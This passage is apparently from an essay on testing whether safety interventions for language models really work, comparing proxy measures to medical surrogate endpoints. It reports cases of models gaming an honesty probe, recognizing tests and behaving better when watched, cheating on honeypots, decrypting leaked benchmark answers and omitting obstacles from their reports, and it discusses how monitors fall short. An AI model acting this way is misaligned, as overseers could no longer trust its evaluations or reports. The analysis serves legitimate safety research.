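For a language model, individual answers take the place of patients, and each lever counts as one trial, which compares the model with and without that lever. The numbers in the following example are invented. The proxy is the score an honesty probe gives an answer, and the target is how honest a careful human checker rates it. Both run from 0 to 100. Levers 1, 2, 3 and 5 change the training data in different ways, while lever 4 rewards the model for a high probe score.

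| Lever | Change in proxy | Change in target predicted from answers | Actual change in target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +10 | +5 | +6 |
| 2 | +15 | +7.5 | +8 |
| 3 | +20 | +10 | +11 |
| 4 | +25 | +12.5 | −4 |
| 5 | +30 | +15 | +15 |

The predictions assume that, in the original model, an answer that scores one point higher on the probe is on average half a point more honest. That relationship describes the model before anyone used a lever, so it leads to the same kind of prediction for all five levers, and the developer can't use it to single out the fourth. Collecting more answers from the original model would only make the developer more confident in the wrong prediction. Even answers from the model trained with lever 4 might not reveal the problem, because a lever can make every answer less honest without changing which ones score higher.

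Comparing the levers does reveal it. The R² across all five levers is 0.02, about as low as for complete response in breast cancer, but it rises to 0.99 when lever 4 is excluded.

This also shows how the two-level test can fail. A developer who tried only the four data levers would have found an almost perfect surrogate and predicted that lever 4 would improve honesty by about 13 points. Buyse and colleagues give the same warning about drugs that work in a new way, whose direct and indirect effects may differ from those of older drugs.

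*Informed decision-making* also describes the surrogate threshold effect, the smallest improvement in the surrogate that lets researchers conclude the outcome will improve too. With the four data levers and a 95 percent prediction interval, the threshold is about 2.5 points on the probe. With all five levers, the line predicts so badly that no rise in the probe score would be enough, so there is no threshold.

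### Checks on a single lever

Most developers won't have many comparable levers to test, and a high R² doesn't explain why a lever works. They can learn more about a single lever by running several checks that each catch a different error.

Steering with a random direction tests whether an effect that looks like control of a concept is just general disruption. Suppose that steering towards honesty cuts false statements from 20 to 12 percent of answers, but adding a random direction of the same size cuts them to 13 percent because the answers become shorter and vaguer. Only one point of the eight-point drop then depends on the honesty direction. A direction for an unrelated concept is a stricter control. When the lever is training data, the equivalent control is training on the same amount of other data, with answers of the same length and format.

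Developers can check whether a lever works by the route they expected by blocking the supposed mediator. Suppose the lever normally prevents 10 dangerous answers in a hundred, but prevents 7 when the mediator is blocked in the model both with and without the lever. Then only about 3 depend on the mediator, and monitoring it would miss most of the lever's effect. Medical researchers usually have to estimate this share using assumptions they can't test, but AI researchers can block the mediator themselves. They have to do so without simply undoing the lever, which is what happened when Zhong and Li projected out the persona direction at the same layer where they had added it.

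Testing a range of doses shows whether a benefit reverses at higher doses. The range should extend beyond the strength the developer plans to use, because later changes to the model can strengthen the effect of the same setting. It should also include negative doses. If steering towards a concept and steering away from it both change behaviour in the same direction, as they did for the average bet in Walsh and Barkett's experiment, the concept probably isn't causing the change.

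Running several safety benchmarks catches harm outside the behaviour the developer set out to change. In the audit of preventative steering, one model's results stayed the same on one benchmark while it complied with more unsafe requests on another. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a blog post by Mowshowitz (2026), relays a newer case from OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026). The two new models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but were more likely to leave out known obstacles when they reported on their work. An average over all the tests could easily have hidden this difference.

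Running more benchmarks also produces more false alarms. If a lever changes nothing and a developer runs 20 independent tests at the 5 percent significance level, the chance that at least one shows a significant change is 64 percent. Developers can deal with this by naming the most important tests in advance and repeating any that give a surprising result.

A developer can catch gaming of the target measure by keeping it out of training, but also has to keep it out of the process of choosing between models. Suppose a developer tries 50 versions of a lever, none of which has any effect, and measures each with a standard error of 2 points. The best one will appear to improve the target by about 4.5 points on average. If the developer measured that version again, the average improvement would be zero. Outsiders can judge this problem only if developers disclose how their tests relate to training.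 OpenAI says its system card for GPT-6 Astra explains this for the alignment evaluations.

Keeping test answers from a model is harder now that models can search the web. BrowseComp tests whether a model can find obscure information online, and some of its answers have leaked into papers and blog posts. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases where the model worked out which test it was taking and decrypted the answers. Anthropic had not trained the model on those answers, but the score no longer measured its ability to search.

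Repeating the test after optimization catches a link that held at first but has since broken. The repeated test measures the target with and without the lever on the model's current answers. In the biography experiment by Wong and colleagues, the probe caught a much smaller share of the false biographies that appeared during reinforcement learning than of those in the probe's training data.

Surrogates in medicine go out of date too. In advanced colorectal cancer, the time until the disease got worse was once an excellent surrogate for survival, with a trial-level R² of 0.98 in 10 trials. Patients whose disease progressed then had few other drugs to try. A later analysis of 22 trials found an R² of 0.46. Buyse and colleagues cite this as an example of new treatments after progression weakening the link. Trials could still measure progression as well as before, but progression had less effect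 on survival.

### When a model recognizes the test

A lever can pass all of these checks and still fail in use if the model behaves better when it thinks it is being tested. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, LessWrong, 2026) defines evaluation awareness as an AI system's ability to recognize when it is being tested. Evaluation invariance is the extent to which the system behaves the same whether or not it believes it is being tested.

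If the model recognizes a share q of tests, its measured rate of misbehaviour is

measured rate = q × (rate when aware) + (1 − q) × (rate when unaware)

Suppose a model misbehaves in 2 percent of the tests it recognizes and 20 percent of those it doesn't. Before safety training it recognizes 30 percent of tests, so the measured rate is 14.6 percent. The training uses artificial dilemmas, so the model learns what they look like and afterwards recognizes 80 percent of tests. The measured rate falls to 5.6 percent. But if the model never mistakes real use for a test, it still misbehaves in 20 percent of real cases.

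Awareness of being tested confounds the comparison between the two versions because it differs between them and also affects their scores. Comparing only the tests that neither version recognized could mislead, because those tests may be unusual. For example, crude temptations may be easier both to recognize as tests and to resist, so this comparison could leave out many of the easier tests. As with any other confounder, it is better to manipulate awareness directly and measure how the scores change.

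In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (September 2025), OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organization that tests AI systems for deception, tested a lever for reducing covert actions, such as secretly withholding relevant information. They taught two reasoning models to consult written rules against such actions, then ran 26 kinds of test that differed from the training. The rate of covert actions fell from 13 to 0.4 percent in o3 and from 8.7 to 0.3 percent in o4-mini.

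The models' written reasoning often mentioned that they might be in a test, so the researchers varied whether the reasoning treated the situation as one. Covert actions became less common when it did and more common when it didn't. This is causal evidence that awareness of being tested reduces covert actions, and the researchers accepted that this awareness might explain part of the improvement. We therefore can't tell from the fall to 0.4 percent how much of the improvement would remain in ordinary use.

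A simpler experiment adds one sentence to the prompt. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) used a honeypot, a task with a deliberate opportunity to cheat. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34 percent of attempts, but in 7 percent when the prompt began with a statement that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. The same sentence lowered Claude Fable 5.1's rate only from 57 to 53 percent.

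These figures come from one environment and a few days' work, and peralice calls them very tentative. The added sentence might also work partly by hinting that the model should behave well, whatever it believes about the rest of the prompt. But other results in the post suggest that honeypots now make models look better behaved than they are. Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10 percent of attempts across a larger set of honeypots, compared with about 30 percent for Claude Opus 5.5, the next best model. Yet it also cheated on an ordinary programming task that happened to have exploitable flaws, and seemed to lie, exaggerate and exploit weak graders about as often as Opus 5.5.

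Developers more readily report how often their models recognize tests than how that recognition changes the models' behaviour. Anthropic used tools that read a model's internal activity to review transcripts of its automated audits. According to cheema, Claude Mythos 5.2 scored high for evaluation awareness in 43 percent of those transcripts, compared with 32 to 36 percent for three earlier models. A high score is supposed to mean that awareness shaped a choice the model made. But cheema finds little or no estimate in the system card of how much awareness changed Mythos 5.2's behaviour, or in which direction. The direction isn't obvious, because a model that thinks it is in a simulation might also behave worse, since nothing real is at stake.

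Awareness of being tested has not risen steadily in OpenAI's models. The trade news site Forkast reports that Apollo Research found a GPT-5.5 checkpoint mentioning tests in 43 percent of samples and GPT-5.6 Sol in 16 percent. Forkast also reports a figure of 41.1 percent for GPT-6 Astra at high reasoning effort. These figures are hard to compare because the settings differed. A lower figure may also mean that a model has become less likely to write down what it notices, rather than less likely to notice a test.

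In the GPT-6.2 system card, OpenAI reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra. Mowshowitz argues that tests become more misleading over time, so a similar score means OpenAI is losing ground. That follows if awareness mainly hides bad behaviour. Suppose two models each misbehave in 5 percent of tests, and neither misbehaves in tests it recognizes. If the first recognizes 40 percent of tests and the second 60 percent, they misbehave in 8.3 and 12.5 percent of the tests they don't recognize. OpenAI could check whether this applies to its own models by changing their awareness directly and reporting both rates.

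### Limits of testing

The harms that matter most are too rare to measure directly. If a model does nothing dangerous in 3,000 independent tests, a developer can be 95 percent confident that the rate is below about one in a thousand. Lowering that bound to one in a million takes about three million tests. If a lever halves a rate of two in a million, a developer would need more than 20 million tests with the lever and as many without it to have an 80 percent chance of a statistically significant result.

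Developers measure something more common than the harm itself, such as how often a model answers dangerous questions in a benchmark. Keeping this measure out of training makes it harder to game, but it is still a proxy for harm in the world. Medicine has the same difficulty. Breast cancer researchers tested complete response against time without relapse, progression or death, which is itself a stand-in for how long patients live. Testing has to stop at some measure that developers can observe, and they must then judge how well that measure tracks the true target.

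The next model may also respond differently to the same lever. For example, if the contrast between Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2 holds up, a developer who had tested only the older model would have concluded that telling a model about a test hardly matters. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists two related limitations of its assessment, that a model's propensities might change suddenly with scale and that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes. Testing a lever on several existing models shows how much its effect varies among them, but its effect on a more capable model may fall outside that range.

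Tests before release leave many questions unanswered, so developers also monitor models in use. OpenAI monitors GPT-6 Astra for misalignment whenever customers have it use tools, but acknowledges that the model is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol. The difficulty seems to be mainly with the model's written reasoning, since Forkast reports that monitors that see only its actions do better than they did with Sol. Reading a model's internal activity could catch thoughts that it doesn't write down. Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that this has become more urgent at Anthropic, partly because Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning.

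Anthropic already bases some of its production monitors on tools that translate a model's internal activity into text, but Lindsey says these tools aren't yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. A developer can use such a monitor to look for problems that other tests missed, but a clean result is not strong evidence that a lever has worked.
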